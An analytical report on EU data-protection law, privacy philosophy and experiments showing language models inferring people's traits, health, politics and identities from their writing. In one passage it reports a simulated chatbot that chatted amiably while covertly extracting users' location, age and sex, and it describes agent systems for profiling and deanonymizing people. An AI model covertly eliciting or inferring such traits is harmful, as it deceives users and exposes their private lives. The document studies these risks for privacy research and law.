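Courts can keep the category of sensitive data broad and adjust what the controller must do about it. The CJEU did this for search engines in *GC and Others v CNIL* (2019), where four people wanted Google to remove links to pages about, among other things, their religion and politics. The court held that the ban on processing sensitive data applies to a search engine, but only within its responsibilities and capabilities, so it must examine a link when the person concerned asks. In May 2025 the higher regional court in Cologne reasoned similarly when it refused, in urgent proceedings, to stop Meta from training AI on public posts. It held that the ban took effect for third parties mentioned in the posts only once they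 objected.

This kind of rule makes sense for a sentence about someone's wife. It would do little for the woman in the grapefruit example, who cannot object to a conclusion she doesn't know about. It also suits saved notes poorly, because a provider can check its own memory files for health data far more easily than a search engine can check the web.

### Enforcement over Grindr

In 2020, the Norwegian Consumer Council complained that Grindr, a dating app for gay, bi, trans and queer people, was sharing users' data with advertising companies. Norway is not in the EU but applies the GDPR, and in December 2021 its data protection authority fined Grindr NOK 65 million, about €6.5 million. The authority held that being a Grindr user "strongly indicates" that a person belongs to a sexual minority, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Norwegian DPA imposes fine against Grindr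 LLC*.

Grindr replied that using the app does not in itself reveal anyone's orientation and that the authority was relying on "ill-founded, sweeping, and discriminatory assumptions" (Sourcepoint, *Norway DPA's privacy fine against Grindr affirmed on appeal*). The objection has some merit, because the authority had to draw the inference itself to protect users from it. But accepting the objection would have left users unprotected against advertisers, who could draw the same inference and had no reason to be careful with it. The appeal body rejected the argument, although the data did not disclose anyone's specific orientation. An appeal court upheld the fine in October 2025.

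On 2 October 2026 the authority fined one of the recipients, Xandr, an advertising technology company now owned by Microsoft. The European Data Protection Board's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000* (2026) summarises the decision. Xandr ran real-time bidding, in which advertisers compete in automatic auctions for space on a user's screen while the page loads. To do this it handled users' advertising identifiers, their IP addresses and the fact that they used Grindr. The authority classed these as data concerning sexual orientation, so Xandr needed explicit consent. Xandr had relied on the consent Grindr collected, which was invalid, and the authority held that each company must verify consent for itself.

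The fine was NOK 92 million, which Chen (2026), in *Norway fined a Microsoft subsidiary $9.6 million*, calls a record. According to Rijo (2026), in *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows*, the authority based the legal maximum on Xandr's own turnover, which limited the fine to €20 million. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover if that exceeds €20 million, so a maximum based on Microsoft's turnover would have been in the billions.

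Xandr did not have to write "gay" in any file to break the law, so the rules can cover inferences that are never stated. The case is less useful as a precedent for assistants, because using Grindr is such strong evidence of sexuality that a test requiring certainty would probably have led to the same result. A regulator that fined a provider over inferences from three innocuous questions would be relying much more heavily on *Lindenapotheke*.

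### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission has tried to ease the rules for AI companies through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. A draft that leaked in early November 2025 would have limited Article 9 to data that "directly reveal" a trait. A partner's name and the woman's question about her manager would probably have lost their protection, however much the three messages revealed together. Only a saved note about her illness would clearly have remained covered.

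The proposal that the Commission published on 19 November 2025 dropped that wording. It left the definition of sensitive data unchanged and added exceptions, including one for developing and operating AI. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, described this exception as applying only if the controller does not aim to process sensitive data but some remains in the material anyway. The exception would therefore depend partly on the controller's intention, although the CJEU had ruled that protection of sensitive data does not depend on it.

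In February 2026 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor published a joint opinion on the EU's digital omnibus package. They opposed the Commission's narrower definition of personal data. They also wanted the exception for sensitive data in AI to have a clearer scope, according to a summary in the presentation *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.

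*EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Truth on the Market, 2026) reported that by May the Council's working text no longer contained the Commission's plan to let companies process personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interest. The position the Council adopted on 21 October 2026 restored the plan as a new Article 88bis. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, and that the European Parliament should settle its own in February 2027. Negotiations between the institutions can begin only after that, so none of this is law yet.

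*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the narrow exception the Council kept for sensitive data. Training material may contain such data only incidentally and as a residue, and a company may not collect them on purpose. If it finds any, it must delete them or, if deletion is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

These conditions suit a training set of scraped web pages in which someone mentions her diabetes, but they fit an assistant's inferences badly. The assistant has to process the woman's messages to answer her, so it is hard to call them residual. A provider that invoked the exception would also have to keep the illness from influencing the output, so the assistant could not use it to warn her about grapefruit. The exception might help a provider whose model incidentally infers a probable illness and does not use it, if the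 final text covers operating AI systems as well as training them. A provider that wants to use or store the inference would still need explicit consent.

Campaigners see a much greater danger in the new Article 88bis. According to *AI* (2026) by noyb, the Austrian privacy organisation that backed the Grindr complaint, the article would let companies do almost anything with personal data in the context of AI, including old chats, because it presumes that their interests prevail. Cornelißen sees less danger in it because the weighing of interests and the right to object both remain. Under either reading, the article concerns the ordinary legal basis. It could make training on the woman's questions about her manager easier, but Article 9 would still apply separately to anything that reveals her health. The CJEU's broad definition therefore matters more to users, and companies have a stronger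 reason to contest it.

### Why the AI Act's ban does not reach text

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to deduce their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban covers, for example, a camera system that guesses from faces who is gay. There are narrow exceptions, mainly for labelling data and for law enforcement. Consent does not make a prohibited system lawful, although explicit consent would satisfy Article 9 of the GDPR.

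The ban covers only systems that use biometric data, which result from the technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as a face, a fingerprint or a way of walking. The content of a message is not biometric data. In its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the Commission made the same distinction for the related ban on recognising emotions at work and in schools. That ban covers systems that detect emotions from how somebody types, but not from what they write.

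The distinction can produce odd results. The ban would apply if an assistant's provider used the sound of a man's voice to estimate whether he is gay, but not if it converted his speech to text and reached the same estimate from his words, even if the second method were more accurate. The list omits health, so the ban would also not cover a system that inferred the woman's illness from her voice. In the text and health cases, the user would have to rely on Article 9.

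## Arguments over whether drawing a conclusion can wrong someone

The CJEU has decided when a provider needs explicit consent to handle data that could reveal an illness, but it has not explained why inferring the illness would wrong anyone. Some philosophers think it would not. If they are right, the woman who asked about grapefruit has no complaint until someone acts on the conclusion. Their case rests on four premises:

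1. The woman disclosed the clues herself, so she gave up any claim over them and over what follows from them.
2. Nobody collected anything new, because the conclusion came from information that the assistant already had.
3. People draw conclusions about each other all the time, and nobody thinks this wrongs anyone.
4. Forbidding people to draw conclusions comes close to forbidding them to think.

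If all four hold, any wrong must lie in how someone obtained the clues or in what someone does with the result. Mainz (2022) defends a careful version of this view in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*. Under his Inference Principle, someone who obtained information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In his example, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis at home. Smith does not realise that this reveals his kidney disease, which he would rather Tom did not know about. Tom infers that Smith has the disease, and Mainz finds it implausible that this violates Smith's right.

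Mainz thinks the same holds when a computer draws the conclusion. In Mainz's example, Tim, a data scientist, trains a model on public data and finds that owners of a certain pickup truck usually vote Republican. His neighbour Jones keeps his politics to himself but has often boasted to Tim about owning that truck. Tim has the computer estimate how Jones votes.

### Giving away the clues

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1975 that someone who leaves a private picture where visitors can hardly avoid seeing it has waived her right over it, even if she left it there by accident. Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, point out that the same reasoning would cover anything a visitor could infer from the picture. They reject this reasoning, partly because of an app called Radar.

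The Samaritans, a charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline in Britain and Ireland, launched an app called Radar in 2014. It scanned the public tweets of everyone a user followed and alerted the user when somebody seemed to be in distress, without telling the person who wrote them. The charity argued that privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public. Critics accused it in a petition of sharing sensitive information about people's mental health, and the charity took the app down for good nine days after launch.

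Rumbold and Wilson argue that people can waive a right only on purpose. Someone who absent-mindedly leaves the keys in her car has not given the car away. Likewise, a person keeps her right over information that she did not mean to reveal and did not know others could infer. Their main example is Annabel, an actress who posts her DNA online to promote medical research, not knowing that an expert can use it to discover her rare genetic disorder. A researcher named Brian does so and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson conclude that Brian violates her right, although she published the data herself.

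Mainz uses a reply from Lauritz Munch, another philosopher at Aarhus. On some accounts, consent is an act of communication, so people can consent without intending to. In *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, Munch and Mainz give the example of a traveller who tries to order a coffee in a foreign language but instead asks someone to paint his car. Mainz adds that many people now know companies draw inferences from what they share online.

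This reply shows that accidental waivers are possible, but it does not show that the woman made one. By asking about grapefruit, she communicated that she wanted an answer, and it is hard to read that as permission to assess her health for any other purpose. Mainz also concedes that if Tom had asked Smith for the facts knowing what they would reveal, and knowing that Smith did not know, Tom might have obtained them by deception, and the Inference Principle would not protect him. By the same reasoning, the principle would not protect an assistant that asked innocuous questions to build a health profile. Providers also usually know more than their users about what a model can infer, and Mainz leaves open whether keeping quiet about that amounts to deception.

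Rumbold and Wilson limit their claim to information that one has reason to think the person would want to keep private. They therefore consider it acceptable to estimate from tweets who has the flu, but not to look for suicidal thoughts, because flu carries no stigma and people who tweet about their symptoms do not seem to mind.

They acknowledge that this standard may fail minorities. An English villager who shares a photo of an Orthodox Jewish neighbour with her hair uncovered may not know that she considers her hair private. They answer that people should consider how likely someone is to belong to a minority with different norms. An assistant could follow this advice only by estimating the user's religion, which is itself an inference about a sensitive trait.

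### Whether anything new comes into being

The assistant collected nothing beyond what the woman typed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers a similar case under Indian law, in which an AI agent handling a borrower's loan infers that she is a woman in a small town. It argues that inferring is itself a form of processing, and that the borrower had agreed to loan servicing, which does not obviously include working out protected traits. On this view the inference is unlawful, whether or not it leads to discrimination, because nobody told her about that purpose. India's data protection board has not yet ruled on this argument.

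Mainz's more abstract defence is that information is closed under entailment, meaning that whoever has the premises already has whatever follows from them logically. This works for the inference about Smith's kidneys. But Munch and Mainz themselves distinguish such inferences from statistical ones, in which the premises can be true and the conclusion false. Even if 90% of the people who drive a certain car vote Republican, a particular driver may not.

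The three questions about grapefruit, the appointment and tiredness support only a statistical inference that she is ill, so she cannot have disclosed her illness merely by asking them. The assistant had no estimate of her health until it combined the questions with general medical knowledge.

Mainz also offers a second defence that does not depend on entailment. It adapts the American philosopher Robert Nozick's idea that a distribution of goods is just if it arose from a just starting point through just steps. Mainz finds it hard to see how Tom's inference could wrong anyone if he obtained each fact legitimately and reasoned correctly.

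A program called Creepy, which Rumbold and Wilson discuss, is a hard case for this view. It collected the location data hidden in photos that someone had posted and plotted them on a map. A single photo revealed little, but the map showed where the person lived, worked and went out. Mainz could reply that the program obtained the locations illegitimately, because people did not know that their phones recorded them. But a stalker would find the map just as useful if the person had typed in each location herself. Anyone who thinks that compiling such a map wrongs her, even before anyone uses it, must accept that several steps can together wrong someone even if none of them does so alone.

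Much of this debate depends on readers' reactions to invented cases, which vary. In a 2025 article summarised in Aarhus University's *New article by Molly Powell*, Powell argues that philosophers rely too heavily on thought experiments and intuitions to define the right to privacy, though these may be suitable for defining the concept of privacy. The Census judgment offers another approach, because the Constitutional Court reasoned from the effects on people who cannot tell what others know about them.

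### Ordinary guesses and freedom of thought

Rumbold and Wilson's theory has the awkward consequence that deducing something about a person can infringe her right to privacy, even if the deducer tells no one. If Annabel met Sherlock Holmes at a party and he set out to deduce her disorder from her stories, he would infringe her right. A man who deliberately worked out from hints at a family meal that his sister had lost her job would infringe hers. Rumbold and Wilson accept this result, with qualifications. They hold that nobody has a duty to avoid conclusions he cannot help drawing, such as that a friend who serves a bad coq au vin did not spend the summer training as a chef. They also separate infringing a right from violating it, much as lawyers separate interference from violation, so the brother may be justified in telling the family about his sister's job if the family can help her.

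Mainz thinks these qualifications are not enough. Suppose Tim already knows how truck owners vote and knows that he cannot help drawing the conclusion about Jones. Mainz says that, on Rumbold and Wilson's view, Tim would have to look away from the truck and put his fingers in his ears when Jones talked about it. If Tim did not yet know how to reason from the facts, he might have to avoid an introductory logic course. Mainz also finds it implausible that a thought can violate a right. On the usual view, a racist thought does not, though acting on it may. Thomson similarly denied that anyone violates a person's right to privacy by "simply knowing something about him".

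Freedom of thought is a good argument against policing what people think, but a much weaker defense of companies. Nobody can stop Tom from drawing his conclusion without interfering with his mind, but a provider can change or restrict its software without limiting anyone's freedom of thought. Mainz notes that the inference in the truck example does not take place in Tim's mind. He presents this as a strength, since his principle would still cover computers even if some thoughts could wrong people. But it also means that freedom of thought cannot justify the computer's inference, which has to rest on the other premises. Tim's resulting belief may be blameless, but running the analysis was an act. Thomson allowed that looking at someone or listening to her can violate her right, and a manager who has a model search an employee's emails for signs of illness is doing something similar.

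Everyday inference may not be a good guide to what software should be allowed to do, either. Mainz sees no difference in principle when a company draws conclusions about many people or draws them more accurately. But in practice, the woman can guess what a pharmacist might conclude from a question and decide whether to ask it, while she cannot do the same with a model.

Rumbold and Wilson also exclude judgements of character from the right, on the grounds that whether someone is wise or honest is for the moral community to decide and is not a private fact. Extending this exception to software would be risky, because an employer could use a model to rate the woman "unreliable" when the evidence is her medical appointments and tiredness.

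### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum, an American philosopher of technology, holds that privacy consists in information flowing according to the norms of the setting it came from. Her theory, called contextual integrity, does not depend on deciding which facts are private. Each norm has five elements: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the conditions under which it passes, such as consent or confidentiality. Sending a patient's diagnosis to a specialist for treatment follows the norms of healthcare, but sending it to her employer breaks them. Norms are legitimate if they support the purposes of the setting, which in healthcare include treating patients.

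Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) write in *Countering Privacy Nihilism* that inference challenges even this theory, since a series of appropriate flows can produce an inappropriate one. They reply that inference mainly defeats rules based only on the type of data. A rule that protects only medical records is of little use if a model can work out an illness from a question about fruit, but legislators can still regulate who receives the conclusion, in what role and on what conditions. The paper cites American health privacy law, which specifies who may receive health information and what they may do with it. On this approach, the assistant may use the woman's probable illness to warn her but may not pass it to her manager.

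A conclusion that stays inside the model is harder to assess, because it is unclear whether it flows to anyone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats the inference itself as a flow that the person did not start and could not refuse. It is also unclear which norms apply, because people use the same assistant in place of a pharmacist, a secretary or a friend. Engelmann and Nissenbaum accept that some flows have no settled norm, and in those cases they would ask whether the flow supports the purposes of the setting, but that requires first deciding what the setting is.

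*The Danger of Contextual Integrity* makes the practical objection that the theory's complexity gives corporations, which are well funded and litigate often, an advantage in court over the individuals who sue them. A provider's lawyers could argue for years about the norms of talking to an assistant, whereas a rule requiring explicit consent for health data leaves them less to argue about.

### False conclusions

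If the woman is healthy, the conclusion "probably ill" reveals nothing true about her. Mainz sets such cases aside by assuming that the inferences in his examples are correct, and says he would find it strange if producing a false belief about someone violated her privacy. His position is reasonable if privacy means keeping facts secret. But that view alone would give an ill woman a claim and a healthy woman none, even if both lost the same promotion.

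Informational self-determination handles false conclusions better, because it also covers what others wrongly attribute to a person. In philosophy, Rumbold and Wilson offer a similar answer, building on Andrei Marmor's view that the right to privacy protects a reasonable measure of control over how people present themselves to others. Someone whose colleagues wrongly believe they are ill has lost some of that control.

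Engelmann and Nissenbaum expect many inferred traits to be false or nearly meaningless. They criticise the belief that AI can infer everything from everything. In one well-known study they describe, researchers paid online workers to fill in a depression questionnaire, sorted them into depressed and healthy groups, and trained a model to tell the groups apart by the colours in their social media photos, whereas a clinician would take a medical history and interview the patient. Engelmann and Nissenbaum call the study's shortcut conceptual overfitting, meaning that developers force a complex concept onto convenient data that have little to do with it. Errors can also accumulate when one inference serves as evidence for the next, as in a study that used a phone's motion sensor to infer how a person was moving and then inferred their mood from the movement.

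The criticism applies more to some of the woman's messages than to others. Medicines are directly connected with illness, so a question about tablets is much better evidence of it than the colours of a photo. A standing Thursday appointment is much weaker evidence, and an assistant that went from "often tired" to "ill" to "likely to resign" would be basing one doubtful inference on another.

Wachter and Mittelstadt's *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) proposes requiring a controller to explain, before drawing a high-risk inference, why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. The person could afterwards challenge an inference as unreasonable. Under this right, an employer using a model that predicts illness from emails would have to show that its purpose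 was acceptable as well as that the model was accurate.

The proposal has met several objections. Mainz thinks that privacy law should probably not extend to inferences from legitimately obtained information. It is also unclear who should decide which inferences are acceptable. The controller would be the first to justify its inferences, and Engelmann and Nissenbaum ask why those who build and use such systems should have sole authority over whether inferences are legitimate. The right also suits credit scoring better than assistants, because a credit agency draws one kind of conclusion and can describe it beforehand. An assistant's provider could perhaps justify a category of inferences instead, such as the health inferences a model needs to warn of drug interactions. A duty to justify inferences is also hard to enforce if nobody can find them, a limitation that *Data Governance for Generative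 and Agentic AI* acknowledges for its own proposals.

### Probable conclusions

Three clues can raise the probability that the woman is ill to 95%, or to 45% if the clues overlap. Some philosophers think that people have privacy as long as others lack epistemic access to facts about them, which roughly means that others do not know those facts. In an example from Munch's *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy*, someone who reads a diary diminishes the writer's privacy by learning about her. A 45% estimate probably does not amount to learning anything, and even 95% may not be enough. Someone who holds one of a thousand lottery tickets does not know before the draw that it will lose, although the probability of losing is far above 95%.

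Munch nevertheless thinks that statistical inference can violate a person's right to privacy. According to Mainz, Munch finds no good reason, as far as privacy is concerned, to treat looking into someone's private property with an X-ray device differently from predicting the same contents from statistics. X-ray images, like statistical predictions, can mislead, and if both methods give a thief the same confidence about what is in a safe, the owner may well object to both. Mainz agrees that people usually object only to the X-ray, but explains this by how the evidence was obtained, because the X-ray user took something the owner had not disclosed.

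The probability may also disappear before anyone acts on it. Developers choose a cut-off, and Engelmann and Nissenbaum explain that a person with an 80% probability of having a trait is classified as having it if the cut-off is 79%, but not if it is 81%. A manager who reads "ill" in a report will treat the woman as ill whether the underlying probability was 95% or 55%. It would be odd if the provider could defend itself by arguing that the manager did not strictly know she was ill.

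### Other people's data

The conclusion about the woman combined three clues from her with knowledge from other people. In *Predictive privacy*, Mühlhoff (2021) argues that such predictions create ethical problems that a liberal, individual notion of privacy does not capture. Mühlhoff calls the step from statistics about a group to a prediction about one person the "prediction gap". Even if the people whose data produced the statistics gave it anonymously and with full consent, someone outside the group becomes predictable without having agreed to anything.

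Mainz discusses an even clearer case, in which a man who has no Facebook profile and hides his politics sees advertisements for his favourite party because Facebook has inferred his views from those of his friends. Mainz thinks this inference does not violate the man's right, since people draw similar conclusions about their friends' friends all the time. If something is wrong, it may be the targeted advertising, or the way Facebook learned of the friendships, by having users upload their phone contacts.

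Individual consent cannot control these inferences. If the woman refuses to let a provider train on her messages, the model can still draw conclusions from her questions about grapefruit, because it has learned from millions of others who have written about medicines. If she consents, her messages may help the model draw conclusions about people who refused. Requiring her consent to the prediction itself would protect her better, but refusing can be a clue if people with an illness refuse more often than others.

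Even if drawing a conclusion can wrong someone, it doesn't follow that people wrong each other by sharing their own data. Munch and Mainz consider identical twins, Peter and Carl, who have the same genetic risk of heart disease. Peter posts his test result, and Carl, who had kept his own risk secret, accuses Peter of violating his privacy. Munch and Mainz don't decide who is right, but they argue that such cases are rare exceptions. One reason they give is that a right should impose duties only on people who can find out the relevant facts. A man who writes about his truck cannot foresee that his post will help a model predict a stranger's politics. The same principle gives much less of an excuse to a company that builds or runs the model, because the company can test what the model infers.

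Mühlhoff (2023) concludes in *Predictive privacy* that data protection in the age of predictive analytics is a collective matter, and stresses that anonymous data allow predictions about third parties. Removing names therefore protects the people who supplied the data but not the people the model is later used on.

### Conclusions that nobody uses

Some accounts hold that drawing a conclusion about someone wrongs them only if it has consequences. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) defines privacy as protection against harms from the use of personal data, such as discrimination and manipulation. *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law* holds that the mere existence of personal information in a database does no harm, but that inference can endanger people who have disclosed nothing new, for instance when a stalker uses a system to work out where a victim probably is.

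Mühlhoff has given two definitions of a predictive privacy violation, which differ on whether an unwanted prediction is enough. In *The Predictive Privacy Project*, Mühlhoff writes that a person's predictive privacy is violated when someone predicts sensitive information about her without her knowledge and against her will. A fuller definition in Mühlhoff's lecture slides, *Prädiktive Privatheit*, adds that the prediction must affect her chances and well-being.

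| View | Can a conclusion that nobody uses wrong the woman? |
|---|---|
| Mainz | No, if the clues were obtained legitimately |
| *What's Privacy Good for?* | No, because the harm comes from use |
| Mühlhoff, fuller definition | No, because it must affect her chances and well-being |
| Mühlhoff, shorter definition | Yes, if she did not know and would have refused |
| Wachter and Mittelstadt | Possibly, if the inference is invasive in itself, though important decisions are their main concern |
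| Engelmann and Nissenbaum | Only if it reaches someone whom the norms exclude |
| Rumbold and Wilson | Yes, if someone tries to infer what she evidently wants to keep private |
| Munch, as Mainz reports him | Yes, if looking into her safe would wrong her even when nobody used what they saw |

The arguments that drawing a conclusion can wrong someone have in mind a person who wants to find something out. Holmes tries to deduce Annabel's disorder, and the X-ray user wants to know what is in the safe. An assistant that registers a probable illness in passing has no such purpose. Rumbold and Wilson excuse people from the duty not to infer when they cannot help it. A provider could claim the same excuse for a model that cannot answer a question about tablets safely without estimating the user's health, but the excuse would cover only that estimate and its use in that answer.

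## Experiments on how well language models infer traits

Experiments show that language models can infer many traits that people do not state, at least for people who write a lot. Most tests cover ordinary facts such as age and place of residence. Far fewer cover the health, sexuality and political views that Article 9 GDPR protects, and almost none measure how often a model attributes a trait to someone who does not have it.

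### Facebook likes

Computers could infer private traits before chatbots existed. In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel published a study of Facebook likes. *Toward Psychoinformatics*, an overview of how psychologists can use digital data, reports that the study covered more than 58,000 users and predicted sexuality, ethnicity or political attitudes in over 80% of cases.

*Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes how the researchers started from a table showing which of 55,000 items each user had liked. They condensed it into 100 components, which are roughly patterns of likes that tend to occur together, and predicted each trait from a user's scores on them.

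The percentages measure how often the method could tell apart two people from different groups, such as a gay man and a straight man. Picking out the gay men among all users is much harder, because most users are straight. The method also had to learn each trait from many people whose answers the researchers already knew, while a language model does not need separate training for each trait.

### The 2023 study of Reddit users

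*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first thorough test of how well language models infer personal traits. It used 5,814 comments that 520 people had posted on Reddit between 2012 and early 2016, in forums where people were likely to mention personal matters. The study covered eight traits: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth.

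The researchers spent about 112 hours reading the 520 people's profiles and noted the traits they could establish, without asking the people for the true answers. They also recorded how certain they were of each trait and how hard it was to find. They could see the names of the forums, which the models could not, and could use a search engine for difficult cases. They tested the models on the 1,066 answers of which they were at least "quite certain".

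GPT-4, the best of nine models, matched the researchers' answer with its first guess in 85.5% of cases and with one of its first three guesses in 95.2%. The researchers estimated that it cost a hundredth as much as human readers and took a 240th of the time. In one example, which they invented but modelled on real comments, a commuter complains of getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 concluded that the writer came from Melbourne, where drivers often make this manoeuvre.

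These figures come from GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced, but later researchers have largely kept the eight traits and the style of testing, so the meaning of the 85% still matters. Eight traits for 520 people would make 4,160 answers, but the researchers were confident about only a quarter of them, roughly two per person. The score therefore doesn't cover people whose comments gave a careful reader nothing to go on. About a quarter of the scored answers also belonged to the easiest grade, where writers tend to state the trait outright, so part of the score reflects reading rather than inference. The score also measures agreement with human readers, so it would count a shared mistake as a success, for instance if both reader and model took a car enthusiast for a man.

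GPT-4 did not outperform the human readers, who had more information, but it could work at a much larger scale. At the researchers' pace, reading 100,000 people's comments would take more than ten years of full-time work. The Federal Constitutional Court is most lenient towards police analysis that yields no more than officers could realistically have found by hand, and an analysis of this size would clearly fall outside that category.

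The researchers also simulated a chatbot that kept up a friendly conversation while secretly trying to learn users' location, age and sex. Other copies of GPT-4 played the users, with instructions not to reveal these facts. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot guessed correctly 59% of the time. This resembles inference from clues obtained by deception, the only kind of inference that Mainz's principle would not protect.

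### Results for newer models

*A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (2024) introduced SynthPAI, which most later studies use because real profiles are too private to publish. The dataset contains 7,823 comments by 300 invented people, with human-checked labels for the same eight traits. Human readers could not tell the comments from real ones.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, tested six models, including GPT-5, on SynthPAI. They compared a single request, as in the 2023 study, with their own system, AutoProfiler. In AutoProfiler, several copies of a model divide the work of planning, collecting posts, extracting details and resolving contradictions.

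| Trait | GPT-4, real Reddit users (2023) | GPT-5, single request, SynthPAI | GPT-5, AutoProfiler, SynthPAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% | 93.2% | 95.7% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% | 89.4% | 94.8% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% | 81.5% | 92.5% |
| Location | 86.2% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Age | 78.3% | 71.9% | 84.8% |
| Occupation | 71.6% | 78.2% | 97.5% |
| Education | 67.8% | 75.2% | 83.5% |
| Income | 62.5% | 68.4% | 78.9% |

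The 2023 column uses different texts, so it allows only a rough comparison. On the same SynthPAI texts, a single request to GPT-5 scored about two points higher than one to GPT-4, averaged over the eight traits. Dividing the work added about nine points for either model. This second gain may not be robust, because *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and found no advantage for AutoProfiler, which scored 88.3% against 88.7% for a single request. The paper's marking accepted answers that were right at a coarser level, such as the correct country instead of the city, so some of the differences between published scores come from how researchers mark answers.

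Khan and colleagues also tested their system on 93,591 comments by 208 Reddit users who displayed their age or sex next to their user names, and removed comments that directly revealed the answer. The system got 81% of ages and 88.5% of sexes right. A single request was more accurate on the users that every method could handle (95% against 85%), but it failed on seven users whose histories were too long for the model. This is firmer evidence than agreement with human readers because the users stated the answers themselves, though it covers only two traits, neither particularly sensitive.

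The researchers' system, GraphProfiler, lists the comments behind each conclusion. These typically made up only about 3% of what a person had written. When the researchers gave a model only those comments, it still found the trait in 52% of cases, compared with 7.5% for the same number of randomly chosen comments. A few comments can therefore contain much of the evidence, and the person who wrote them is unlikely to remember which ones they were.

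Language models can also infer who wrote a text. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave model-based agents internet access and asked them to identify the people behind pseudonymous texts, including users of the forum Hacker News and participants in a series of interviews run by Anthropic. The agents did so with high precision and matched work that would take a dedicated investigator hours. Under the ruling in *EDPS v SRB*, a text without a name might not be personal data for a company that has no realistic means of identifying the writer. As such agents become cheaper, fewer companies will be able to claim that they lack those means.

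### Health, sexuality and politics

None of the eight standard traits is on the Article 9 list, although a place of birth can hint at ethnic origin. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) gives an ethical reason for this gap, which is that a good test would need the online activity and true sensitive traits of many real people, and such a dataset would itself be a privacy risk. The topic has also attracted little research. Mireshghallah and Li examined 1,322 papers on privacy and AI from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, and found that fewer than 8% dealt with trait inference, leaks by AI agents or the gathering of scattered public facts, combined.

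Du and colleagues looked for sensitive details about 250 very active Reddit users. GPT-4 extracted an average of 86 details per person, and 56% of all the details were sensitive, such as health conditions or family matters. The researchers had no true answers to check the details against, so they judged a sample of 1,000 themselves and kept the details that the model had rated as nearly certain.

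*What Your Posts Reveal* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers all the main sensitive traits, but its subjects are invented. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses thousands of real people but tests only politics.

| Study | Health | Sexual orientation | Religion | Politics | Whose texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staab and colleagues | no | no | no | no | 520 real people |
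| Khan and colleagues | no | no | no | no | 269 invented and 208 real people |
| Peng and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | yes | 50 invented people |
| Lee and colleagues | no | no | no | yes | about 5,500 real people |
| Huang and colleagues | yes | no | yes | no | 10 invented people |

Peng and colleagues had a language model invent 50 people with 28 traits each and decide which traits their social media posts would expose. Each person had ten posts with pictures. A model that saw only the text found 34% of the exposed traits. The share was 71% for an agent that could also examine pictures, search the web and maps, and revisit uncertain guesses when new evidence appeared. The experiments used models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

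The 71% covers everything from food preferences to sexual orientation, so it does not show how often the agent would recognise an illness. The design is also circular, because one language model planted the clues and others looked for them. If the models share stereotypes about how gay men live or what religious people buy, relying on those stereotypes would raise a model's score.

Lee and colleagues studied 3,511 users of the site Debate.org who had declared themselves Republicans or Democrats, and 1,992 Reddit users whose comments were popular in a forum for one party or the other. The researchers inferred the Reddit users' party from the forum, and five people who read samples of the comments agreed with these labels in 85% of cases on average. GPT-4o guessed each user's party from each of their texts separately and rated its own confidence.

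The study reports F1 scores, which combine how often a model's predictions of a group are right with the share of that group it finds. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. For Reddit texts that were not about politics, GPT-4o scored 0.61 on single texts. When the researchers combined its most confident guesses about each person, the score rose to 0.80, close to the 0.83 it reached on political texts. On Debate.org, the combined score for non-political texts was 0.69. Debates about religion revealed more about political leaning than debates about sport, music or fashion. Even a mention of Taylor Swift or Tesla could help the model, because each has become associated with one political side.

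This study is the best available evidence that a model can infer a sensitive trait from real people's unrelated remarks. It also shows that weak clues can together support an inference, as the woman's three questions do. GPT-4o was already an old model when the study appeared, so its scores may understate what current models can do.

A model may also guess someone's politics without using what they wrote. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025), models with web access classified the political orientation of suspended accounts about as accurately as that of active ones. The researchers suspect that the models relied on user names or pictures. The sample was small, but the result suggests that a correct answer can rest on a stereotype.

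### False alarms and people who reveal little

Everyone in Lee and colleagues' sample belonged to one of two political groups of almost equal size. The task is harder in practice, because many people support neither party. The even split also hides the problem of false alarms, which is worst for rare traits.

Other tests do not count false alarms. Peng and colleagues scored only the traits that an invented person's posts revealed, so an agent's score did not fall if it described a healthy person as ill. When they removed the step in which the agent checks its evidence, the share of traits it found rose from 71% to 74%, although its answers became less specific and missed more of the sensitive detail. Staab and colleagues likewise scored only traits that human readers could establish. If the woman who asked about grapefruit is healthy, none of these tests shows how likely a model is to infer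 that she is ill.

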